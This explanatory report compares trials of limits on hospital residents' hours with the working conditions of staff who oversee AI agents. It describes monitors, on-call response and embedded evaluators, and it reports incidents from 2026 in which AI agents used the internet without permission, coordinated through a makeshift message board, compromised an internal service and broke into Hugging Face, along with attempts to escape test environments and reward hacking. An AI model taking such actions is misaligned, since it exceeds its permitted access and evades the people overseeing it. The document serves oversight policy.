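Researchers have tested limits on American hospital doctors' hours in large trials that randomly assigned doctors or whole hospitals to different rules. The limits for reactor operators, pilots and controllers are based mostly on laboratory experiments, surveys and comparisons of rosters.

The trials involve residents, who have finished medical school and are training in a hospital. First-year residents are called interns. Residents spend their shifts examining patients, prescribing drugs and carrying out procedures, which isn't oversight. But a ward, like a control room, has to be staffed all night, so the trials can show what else changes when a hospital shortens its shifts.

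### Eighty hours a week

In 1984 Libby Zion, an 18-year-old, died in a New York hospital in the care of residents working long shifts. New York State later limited residents' hours, but national limits came only in 2003. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the published plan for one of the trials, New Zealand's limit had been 72 hours a week since 1985, and European law has limited trainee doctors to 48.

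The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), a private body that accredits training programmes, set the American limit at 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. In principle, a resident can therefore work two 100-hour weeks and then two 60-hour weeks. Even the 80-hour average is above the 72 hours that an American reactor operator may work in any one week.

The weekly limit has stayed at 80 hours, but the ACGME has twice changed the maximum length of a shift. The shift lengths below include the extra hours it allows for tasks such as handing patients over.

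| Rules from | Longest shift for interns | Longest shift for other residents |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| 2011 | 16 hours | 28 hours |
| 2017 | 28 hours | 28 hours |

Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained in 2004 that the ACGME had introduced its rules to prevent government regulation, and that the rules included no fines and too little protection for whistleblowers. The ACGME can withdraw a programme's accreditation, which is a stronger sanction than the oil industry's trade association has. But losing accreditation would also harm the programme's residents, so they have a reason not to report violations.

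### A fourth intern in Boston

The first of the four main trials took place in two adult intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in 2002 and 2003. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared the interns' usual schedule with one that had no shifts of 24 hours or more. Each intern worked three weeks on one schedule in one unit and three weeks on the other schedule in the other unit. The researchers randomly assigned a schedule to each unit.

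On the usual schedule, three interns took turns staying overnight. They were scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week and up to 34 hours at a stretch. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, with 60 to 63 scheduled hours a week and shifts of up to about 16 hours. Interns often stayed late on both schedules, but on the new one they worked almost 20 fewer hours a week and slept almost an hour more a day.

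Doctors followed the interns day and night for a total of 5,888 hours to look for errors. Two other doctors, who didn't know which schedule an intern had been on, then classified each error. An error was serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. Interns made 36 per cent more serious errors on the usual schedule, with its long shifts, than on the new one (136.0 against 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days).

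The difference was largest for diagnostic errors, at 18.6 per 1,000 patient-days against 3.3. But these rates are based on only 24 and 3 errors, respectively, so the ratio of more than five to one is imprecise.

Most of the serious errors did no detectable harm, often because somebody intercepted them. In one case, a nurse noticed that an intern had ordered ten times the intended dose of a drug. The trial was too small to show whether shorter shifts prevented injuries. Interns caused 21 per cent fewer preventable injuries per patient-day on the new schedule, but chance could explain the difference. For all staff in the two units, the rate was nearly the same on both schedules.

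The doctors who observed the interns also knew which schedule the interns were on, which could have affected what they noticed. Having independent reviewers classify the incidents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the reviewers could judge only what the observers had recorded.

The shorter schedule used four interns instead of three. Three interns working 77 to 81 hours a week provide 231 to 243 hours in total, and four working 60 to 63 hours provide 240 to 252. The hospital therefore shortened each intern's week without reducing the total time that interns spent on the units.

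### Surgery and internal medicine

The next two trials tested the opposite change. By then the ACGME had limited interns to 16-hour shifts, but it let some programmes ignore this and other limits on shift length. These programmes still had to observe the 80-hour weekly average, give residents an average of one day off a week and keep them on call no more often than every third night. Neither trial therefore tested what would happen without a weekly limit.

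The FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 general surgery programmes to standard or flexible rules for the 2014–15 academic year. About 9.1 per cent of patients died or had a serious complication within 30 days under the flexible rules, and 9.0 per cent did under the standard ones. Residents on flexible hours were less likely to report leaving during an operation (7.0 per cent against 13.2 per cent) or handing over a patient with an active problem (32.0 per cent against 46.3 per cent).

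Surgical interns spend less than half their time in the operating theatre, where more senior surgeons supervise them, so their tiredness may have had only a small effect on surgical deaths. Even so, the ACGME relied on FIRST when it restored long shifts for interns in every specialty in 2017.

The results for patients in internal medicine came two years later, from the iCOMPARE trial. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reported on 63 programmes randomly assigned to standard or flexible rules for the 2015–16 academic year. The main outcome was the change in deaths within 30 days of admission, compared with the year before. The ACGME, whose rules the trial tested, paid part of the cost.

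Becker's Hospital Review's *Longer resident shifts don’t threaten patient safety, study finds* gives the death rates. In the flexible programmes, the rate fell from 12.6 per cent to 12.5. In the standard programmes, it fell from 12.7 per cent to 12.2. The difference between the two changes was

(12.5 − 12.6) − (12.2 − 12.7) = 0.4 percentage points,

in favour of the standard rules.

Silber and colleagues had designed a non-inferiority trial, so they nevertheless concluded that the flexible rules had not been worse for patients. In such a trial, investigators choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept, and the data must rule out an increase that large. The method works like the equivalence test for pilots' rest breaks, but it tests only whether flexible hours are worse, because a finding that they saved lives would not be a reason to reject them.

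The margin in iCOMPARE was one percentage point. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.93 points, so the flexible rules narrowly passed. They would have failed with a margin of half a point. The data were also consistent with no increase.

In the same trial, the flexible rules did not meet the test for readmissions within 30 days or for unusually long stays. This means the data couldn't rule out an increase larger than the margin, not that the flexible rules made these outcomes worse.

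Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, called the margin unreasonable. It would have allowed the death rate to rise from 12.5 to 13.5 per cent, although most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. If medical errors cause a tenth of the deaths, they cause 1.25 deaths per 100 patients. If longer shifts increased fatal errors by 36 per cent, as they increased serious errors in Boston, they would cause another 0.45 deaths per 100 patients, which is less than half the margin.

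Both critics had worked on the Boston trial and had long argued for shorter shifts, but their objection is strong. In the investigators' defence, halving the margin would have required roughly four times as much data, which could have meant about 250 programmes instead of 63.

### How much the interns slept

iCOMPARE also measured sleep and alertness in 398 interns, 205 of them in flexible programmes, according to NHLBI's *Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE)*. Physician's Weekly (2019) reported that average sleep under flexible hours was non-inferior. It came to 6.85 hours a day, compared with 7.03 under the standard rules, a difference of about ten minutes. The investigators could not establish non-inferiority on a reaction-time test.

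Acute fatigue is the main concern with a 28-hour shift, but sleep averaged over several days is better suited to detecting cumulative fatigue. An intern who sleeps for two hours on call and ten the next night has the same average as one who sleeps for six hours on both nights, but is far more likely to be impaired at the end of the long shift.

### More sleep and more errors

The most surprising results came from ROSTERS, a trial in six paediatric intensive care units between 2013 and 2017. The investigators, who again included Landrigan and Czeisler, expected shorter shifts to reduce errors, as they had in Boston. Each unit spent eight months on its usual schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months with shifts of no more than 16 hours, in random order. All the residents were in their second year or later, so the changing rules for interns didn't affect them.

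| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Average working week | 68.4 hours | 61.9 hours |
| Average sleep per week | 49.1 hours | 52.9 hours |
| 24-hour periods with under 4 hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

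As intended, residents on the shorter shifts slept more and performed better on tests of alertness. But they made 23 per cent more serious errors per patient-day, or 53 per cent more after the investigators adjusted for differences between units and periods. Greater fatigue is unlikely to have caused the increase.

The results also varied widely between units. After the same adjustment, residents' errors rose in three units, fell in one and showed no clear change in two. The changes ranged from a fall of about three-quarters to an almost sixfold rise. With so much variation, the average across the six units is a poor guide to what would happen in another unit.

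Errors rose in the three units where residents had the most patients to begin with, and fell in the one where they had the fewest. If workload did not affect the results, this pattern would occur by chance only once in 60 times. But the investigators looked for the pattern after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Czeisler explains that residents in one unit had four or five patients each before the change, while those in another already had ten. He says a 25% increase in the second group's load could bring a resident to "a breaking point".

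### Workload, handovers and other explanations

If a hospital shortens shifts without hiring anyone, either each doctor has more patients at a time or somebody else takes over the work. The Boston trial avoided this by using a fourth intern. ROSTERS left each unit to arrange its own staffing, and the number of patients per resident rose by 31 per cent. The shorter working week alone would have raised it by about 10 per cent, so the rest probably came from how the units reorganised their staff and from a slightly higher number of patients.

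The investigators tried to separate the effect of workload from that of shift length by adjusting for the number of patients per resident. With shorter shifts, errors were 46 per cent lower in one version of the analysis, 26 per cent lower with workloads grouped into four bands, and 32 per cent higher with three bands. Because the direction of the estimate changed with the number of bands, the analysis can't show that shorter shifts would have been safer with constant staffing.

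A regulator may still need the unadjusted result. The workload-adjusted result estimates what shorter shifts would do if hospitals hired enough doctors to cover them. The ACGME's 2011 rules neither set a firm workload limit nor provided money for extra staff, so hospitals could respond much as the six units did. The National Academy of Medicine had warned in 2008 against cutting hours without paying for adequate staffing.

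Another drawback of shorter shifts is that they require more handovers. A doctor who has watched a patient get worse for ten hours knows things that may never reach the next doctor. In Boston, the researchers gave interns a standard handover form and an hour of overlap in the evening. Errors fell, even though only some teams used these well and night interns were often unaware of details about patients who had arrived that day.

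In ROSTERS, residents handed over more patients each evening in all six units, but safety clearly worsened in only three. This suggests that handovers alone don't explain the increase in errors, though some units may have been better at them. The investigators compared the units' procedures and found no obvious pattern.

The trials' results differ partly because they measured different outcomes. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* argues that researchers should separate errors without consequences from harm and deaths. Boston and ROSTERS counted errors, most of which were caught or did no harm, while FIRST and iCOMPARE counted deaths or complications. Shorter shifts could reduce an intern's mistakes without changing the death rate, particularly in a hospital where nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch most mistakes.

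Actual schedules in FIRST and iCOMPARE may also have differed less than the rules did. Flexible programmes could schedule longer shifts but didn't have to. If only half of them did, a true increase of one percentage point in deaths at those programmes would be an increase of only half a point across the whole flexible group. Such a weak contrast makes a new policy look less effective in most trials, but makes it more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial.

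Hospitals also don't always know how long residents really work, because residents usually log their own hours. *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards*, by teachers of emergency medicine, says that a resident who stays with a sick patient has to write an explanation, which feels like a punishment. It also raises the concern that the rules encourage a "clock punching" mentality. A resident who wants to avoid the paperwork can leave on time or under-report the extra hours, and under-reporting makes compliance look better than it is.

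### Who agreed to take part

In Boston, interns gave written consent before the researchers assigned their schedules. In FIRST and iCOMPARE, programmes agreed to take part, but residents and patients generally had no say in which rules applied to them. In late 2015, Public Citizen and the American Medical Student Association asked the federal office that oversees research on people to investigate both trials. The two groups argued that longer shifts put patients at risk of errors and residents at risk of car crashes, needle injuries and depression.

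Supporters of the trials replied that interns had worked such shifts until 2011 and that more senior residents still did. They argued that the ACGME could have changed the rules for every hospital without asking anyone, and that a trial would at least show what the change did. They also thought doctors didn't know which rules were safer for patients.

ROSTERS supports that last point, because patients whose doctors worked the shorter shifts were exposed to more errors. The reply is less convincing for the residents. Earlier research had linked very long shifts to car crashes among interns, and a resident who disliked the assigned rules couldn't easily move to another programme. The ROSTERS investigators asked residents for consent to collect identifiable information about them and told patients' families about the trial, although the ethics boards waived the requirement for the families'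 consent.

### Reviews and smaller trials

Other studies haven't settled the matter. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French advice on staffing intensive care units, describes a trial in which Parshuram and colleagues compared 12-hour, 16-hour and 24-hour shifts and found no difference in harm to patients, residents' well-being or continuity of care. The French panel suggested no more than four night shifts a month, at least three days apart, but classed both limits as expert opinion.

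A systematic review, *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, found 14 studies of residents' own safety, including their fatigue and attention. Six were randomised trials, and their results conflicted. In one trial, children's doctors on shorter shifts had fewer lapses of attention, while another found no clear difference in fatigue. In a third, emergency doctors' thinking suffered after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift.

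## Oversight staff at AI developers: who they are and what binds their hours

Companies that build AI systems employ people to check what those systems do. The main AI laws don't limit these workers' hours. Ordinary labour law limits them in Europe, with exceptions, but hardly limits them in the United States.

Much of the oversight work concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. Developers use agents for their own research and programming, and test new ones before release. Four groups of people oversee these agents. The companies say software does most of the continuous watching, so none of the four groups does quite the same job as a reactor operator monitoring a panel.

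| Role | Main kind of work | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewers | Judging a queue of suspicious cases | Reads the records and picks out the cases |
| Incident responders | On-call duty, day and night | Raises the alarm and sometimes blocks the action |
| Evaluators who advise on release | Expert judgement, often to a deadline | Runs many of the tests |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Expert judgement, inside the company for weeks or months | Supplies records and testing tools |

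### People who review alerts

Every agent leaves a transcript of what it did and, often, its reasoning. A second AI model, called a monitor, reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers then decide whether the flagged activity is a real concern and what to do about it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls this monitoring "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted.

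Unlike an airport screener, who has to look at every bag while passengers wait, a person who reviews alerts about AI agents sees only the cases the monitor selects, and those can usually wait until morning. A tired reviewer can therefore go home without leaving the agents unmonitored, although cases pile up and the company takes longer to discover a real problem.

There is too much material for people to read it all. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched for past incidents in 2026, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours, or 74 years of full-time work.

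Some monitoring also happens in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company introduced after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. This program sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious. When it detects an agent trying to escape its test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, who therefore doesn't have to react within seconds.

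To test their monitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, plant transcripts of harmful behaviour and check whether the monitor flags them. This is a seeded test of the software, but it doesn't reveal what happens when a flagged case reaches a person. Suppose that a monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful transcripts, later filters keep 80 per cent of those, and reviewers escalate 75 per cent of the ones they see. The share that leads to action is

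0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54.

GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many reach a human reviewer. A company that published only the flag rate would look much safer than it was if few flagged attacks reached a reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees have flagged independently, which proves little if employees notice only obvious cases.

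GovAI wants companies to publish the share of planted cases that reviewers escalate and how long detection takes. These figures would measure the performance of people who review alerts, much as hit rates do for baggage screeners. Both measures are less reliable if the people being tested can spot the planted cases.

Developers also plan to automate more of the reviewers' work. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, sets a target of January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks by its users with "minimal or no human involvement". By the same date, the company wants AI to search central records of all its critical development work for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

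### Responders on call, and the incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A technical report by OpenAI gives the dates when its staff noticed something and describes what they decided.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around Tuesday 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission |
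| Saturday 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| Sunday 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had compromised an internal software service, and took it offline |
| Tuesday 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
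| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Sunday 19 July | A third alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began containing them |

More than three weeks passed between the June alert and the containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June decision among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

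All three alerts came at a weekend, when a company depends heavily on whoever is on call. But the timeline doesn't show how long those people had been awake or how many other alerts they had handled. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour didn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that in early July the leaders in charge of detection and response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages between agents. A well-rested person could have made the same decision on 27 June.

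OpenAI now pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

The new default matters for fatigue, although OpenAI didn't introduce it for that reason. A responder who is unsure at 3 a.m. no longer needs to justify stopping a test, and if a responder sleeps through the page, the company loses a test run, provided the automatic shutdown works. The word "conclusively" is the weak point, because OpenAI hasn't published a numerical threshold for certainty, and someone woken by five false alarms may dismiss a sixth alarm too quickly.

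The company says, based on its own reconstruction, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but a page helps only if the person who receives it stops the test. In June, the responders received an alert and let the test continue.

Hugging Face's staff dealt with the same incident from the other side. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) thanks employees who responded "around the clock" and says a serious alert will now page someone within minutes on any day of the week. Both companies responded by strengthening on-call duty, but neither one's list of changes includes a minimum rest period for people who have worked during the night.

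### Evaluators inside and outside the company

Other staff decide whether a model is safe enough to use or release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, assesses what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises safety and security more broadly.

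Independent organisations also advise. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, published eight assessments of particular companies' models, monitoring or risk reports between March and early November 2026. They include pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

This work is expert judgement, so a 20-minute limit on screen-watching would make little sense. The more likely risk is cumulative fatigue in the weeks before a launch, and a company can ease the pressure by postponing the launch. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model after seeing failures its earlier tests hadn't captured. It built new tests and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

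Software is taking over much of the testing. Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its safeguards with outside experts who had competed for payments (bug bounties) for getting past its filters on biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two while the experts had taken weeks or months. Someone still has to decide whether the results justify a release, and may now have to decide sooner.

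Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. In the summer of 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and that their devices never left the building. These rules protected secrets but probably also limited the researchers' working day.

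Later arrangements are larger and less restrictive. Six METR researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

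Oversight staff who can take their laptops home can keep working there, so leaving the office no longer puts an incidental limit on their hours. External evaluators don't work for the developer, so a limit on the developer's own employees wouldn't automatically cover them, much as an American nuclear plant doesn't count hours that a contractor worked for another company.

### What AI laws require

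Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty on competence. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and biometric identification.

Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule sets a minimum number of people but doesn't limit how long they have been working, so two exhausted people can satisfy it.

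These articles have little bearing on the four groups described here, because an agent that writes code for its own developer isn't normally a high-risk system. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into use.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company's management commits to overseeing the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks. These resources include staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum number of staff, so a company with two people reviewing alerts and one with 200 could each claim to have provided enough.

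California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical incidents and handles risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The Act also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. That job description covers many oversight staff, but the Act doesn't set minimum staffing levels or rest periods for them.

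If a developer promised minimum staffing or rest in its published framework, California could penalise it for breaking the promise. This would make a voluntary practice close to a fixed limit, but it also gives cautious companies a reason not to publish specific minimums. Anthropic's public roadmap sets deadlines for tools and policy proposals, but it sets none for hiring reviewers and does not include maximum hours.

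Incident-reporting laws set deadlines for companies. California requires a report on a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a general deadline of 72 hours. A company can comply with either law by bringing in a rested second team or by keeping the first team at work all weekend.

### What labour law adds

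In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act requires many employers to pay time and a half after 40 hours a week, but it doesn't cap adults' hours. The overtime rule exempts salaried professionals and many computer specialists who earn above a threshold. Most engineers and researchers at AI developers probably fall within an exemption, so their employers can page them at 3 a.m. and expect them at a 9 a.m. meeting without paying overtime.

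Contractors who review cases for an hourly wage are more likely to qualify for overtime pay. Overtime pay makes long shifts more expensive for the company but doesn't prohibit them. It can also give staff a reason to oppose an hour limit, as it did for the electrical workers' union in the dispute over nuclear plants.

The EU's Working Time Directive is much stricter. It normally gives workers 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and a further full day off each week, and it limits the average working week to 48 hours, usually measured over up to four months. Britain's rules are similar, except that workers can opt out of the 48-hour average.

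Suppose a responder in Dublin finishes work at 6 p.m. and a page wakes her at 3 a.m., after nine hours of rest. If she works until 4 a.m., a plain reading of the directive wouldn't let her start again until 3 p.m., 11 hours later. National law can allow exceptions, normally with equivalent rest later. A salaried colleague in San Francisco who worked the same hours would have no federal right to a later start.

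Time spent waiting for a page can also count as work in Europe. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Belgian volunteer firefighter, who had to wait at home and reach the station within eight minutes, was working throughout his standby time. Under later rulings, the answer depends on how seriously the conditions restrict a person's free time. OpenAI's rule gives teams half an hour to decide whether an alert is false. The responder has to wake up, log in and investigate within that time, so the rule leaves less freedom than it may seem. The frequency of pages also matters, and standby time might not count as work for a responder who gets one page a month.

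Under the directive, countries can exempt "managing executives or other persons with autonomous decision-taking powers" from its main limits. At an AI developer, this exemption may cover a senior researcher who chooses when to work, but it almost certainly doesn't cover an alert reviewer on a roster.

### Evidence of strain

Accounts of long hours at AI developers are easy to find, but they rarely concern oversight staff. In a February 2025 memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told employees working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. By comparison, American reactor operators may average at most 54 hours a week during normal operation. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that during the seven-week push to launch its Codex coding agent, he worked until 11 p.m. or midnight most nights and also worked most weekends.

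These accounts describe a work culture and one person's sprint, not measured average hours. Release evaluators work to the same launch dates as the engineers, so their hours may rise at the same time, but nobody appears to have published figures for evaluators' hours.

There is better evidence that reviewers have had too much to check. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, called environments, some of which accidentally reward cheating. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than it could vet them. Software flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each, and problems began to arise faster than the company could filter or fix them.

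Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month in April and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and withdrew them until they were fixed. A developer can stop producing work for its oversight staff more easily than a nuclear plant can for its control room, and the pause did more to reduce the backlog than a shorter shift would have.

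Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to tiredness. The reviewers may have been overloaded or have learnt to expect false alarms, like the baggage screeners who reported fewer threats when threats were rare. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which addresses the expectation of false alarms more directly than overload.

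People who approve an agent's actions one at a time face a similar problem. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warns of "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The company's solution was to confine the agent to a restricted area where most actions need no approval, which cut requests by 84 per cent in its own use.

AI-written code adds to reviewers' workload. In 2006 SmartBear, which sells code-review software, published a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. It recommended that reviewers read no more than about 400 lines at a time and stop after 60 to 90 minutes, because they find fewer defects beyond those limits. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need ten hours to review 4,000 lines of new code. The study predates AI-written code and SmartBear had a commercial interest, but the time limit is broadly consistent with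 research on vigilance.

The concern about embedded evaluators is the size of their team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities but doesn't suggest a ratio.

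Other proposals deal with access and independence. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argue that anyone embedded in a company shouldn't have other significant business with it. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal in December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access. None of these proposals includes a limit on hours.

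### The case for leaving the rules alone

Opponents of an hours rule for AI oversight staff have several good arguments. Software doesn't get tired, and it now does the part of the job that most resembles a night shift in a control room. A rule that pauses a test whenever nobody can rule out danger protects against responders who are tired, confused or absent. Developers also change their procedures every few months, so by the time a regulator's detailed limit takes effect, the job it was written for might no longer exist.

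Oversight staff are also scarce. If only three people understand a monitoring system, sending one home after 12 hours could leave a serious incident to someone who knows the system less well. The hospital trials showed that shorter shifts can make care worse when hospitals don't add staff. The best-documented failure so far, the decision of 27 June, can be explained without fatigue.

The argument from automation is weakest for on-call staff. Better monitors send more alerts at night, at least until false alarms fall, and staff still have to decide whether to restart a test or dismiss a warning. They also need the same amount of sleep whatever software the company uses. A rule on rest after a night page could therefore remain useful through several generations of monitoring tools, while a rule on how many transcripts to review per hour would probably become outdated sooner.

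The lack of fatigue-related incidents is also hard to interpret, as it was for American nuclear regulators in 2001. OpenAI's timeline records its agents' actions to the minute. Investigators would also need to know when each responder had started work and last slept to find out whether tiredness affects decisions like the one in June.

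## A staffing rule for an AI monitoring desk: three drafts compared

This section uses an invented monitoring desk to show how each kind of rule would work. An AI developer runs agents around the clock, and a monitor flags suspicious transcripts. The company has decided that alerts about its most capable agents can't wait until morning, so one reviewer is always on duty. The reviewer dismisses harmless alerts and escalates the rest to an on-call engineer, who can stop the agents. Five people share the desk in 12-hour shifts that change at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Reviewers normally get 24 alerts per shift and spend about 15 minutes on each, or about six hours.

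### Three short rules

The first draft, the hours draft, sets fixed limits:

> No reviewer works more than 12 hours in a shift or more than four shifts in a row. Reviewers get at least 11 hours off between shifts, and 48 hours off after a fourth shift in a row. No reviewer averages more than 48 hours a week over any six weeks, excluding weeks of leave. All work for the company counts, except handovers of up to 15 minutes.

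The test draft sets a performance standard:

> The company chooses its own hours. An outside tester plants at least one alert about harmful behaviour in every shift. Over any 26 weeks, reviewers must escalate at least 90 per cent of the planted alerts by day and 90 per cent by night, and no more than 10 per cent of harmless alerts. If they fail, the company runs the agents only by day until the tester accepts a new roster.

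The approval draft combines fixed limits with an alternative:

> The hours draft applies unless a regulator approves something else for a named roster or kind of event. The company must show that reviewers will be at least as alert as they would be under the hours draft. No approval may allow more than 14 hours in a shift, less than 10 hours off between shifts or more than 60 hours in any seven days. Approvals expire after six months, and the company must report each use within three days.

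All three drafts also require the company to pause the agents whenever nobody is at the desk. Because the company can do this, strict hour limits cost it much less than they would cost a nuclear plant.

| | Hours draft | Test draft | Approval draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, within the numbers | The company on hours, the tester on results | The company within the numbers, the regulator beyond them |
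| What the company records | Logins, rosters and other work | Every planted alert, the decision and the time it took | Logins and rosters, plus the evidence for each approval and every use of it |
| What an auditor can verify | Whether the hours match the logins | Whether the scores are right, but not who was tired on a given night | Whether the company kept the conditions, and with expert help whether the evidence was good |
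| How a company could cheat | Unlogged calls and meetings on days off | Planted alerts that reviewers recognise | Calling an ordinary staff shortage a special event |

### How many people one seat needs

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If reviewers spend a fifth of their paid time on leave, ill or in training, the company must pay for 168 / 0.8 = 210 hours. That takes 5.25 people on 40-hour weeks, or 3.9 people on 54-hour weeks, the maximum average allowed for American reactor operators.

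| People employed | At work in an average week | Hours each must work that week |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.6 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 42 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 70 |

Five people can therefore keep to the 48-hour average, but four can't unless they take less leave than usual. The company would need to start with seven people to be able to lose two and still comply. On 40-hour weeks, seven people provide 280 paid hours, a third more than the desk needs. Reviewers could use the spare time to improve the monitor or investigate old cases.

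Breaks add to the total. The *Shift Operations & Handoff Standard*, an unofficial template for security teams, gives people on 12-hour shifts a half-hour meal break and another 15 minutes every three hours. If a colleague covered those breaks, the desk would need nearly six people. Without cover, alerts would wait, which is probably acceptable for 15 minutes if the most severe ones go straight to the on-call engineer.

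Security operations centres, which watch company networks for attacks, are the existing workplaces most similar to the monitoring desk. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that 79 per cent of them operate around the clock and that the most common staffing level is ten full-time people. Those ten also respond to incidents, study threats and maintain the systems, but even if they only watched, they could keep just under two seats filled at all hours. The desk's five reviewers are therefore a realistic number for a single seat, though the desk would be short if one resigned.

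### What on-call teams do

A company can get round-the-clock cover without keeping someone awake at a desk all night. Packt's *Aligning Security Operations with the MITRE ATT&CK Framework*, a handbook for security teams, lists alternatives: an outside firm, offices in different time zones, or an on-call roster.

According to Google's *Being On-Call*, the engineers who keep its services running spend at most 25 per cent of their time on call. With two people on call at once, a single site needs at least eight engineers, each on call for one week in four. When a service has enough work, Google prefers two sites in different time zones, with at least six engineers each, so that nobody has to work nights.

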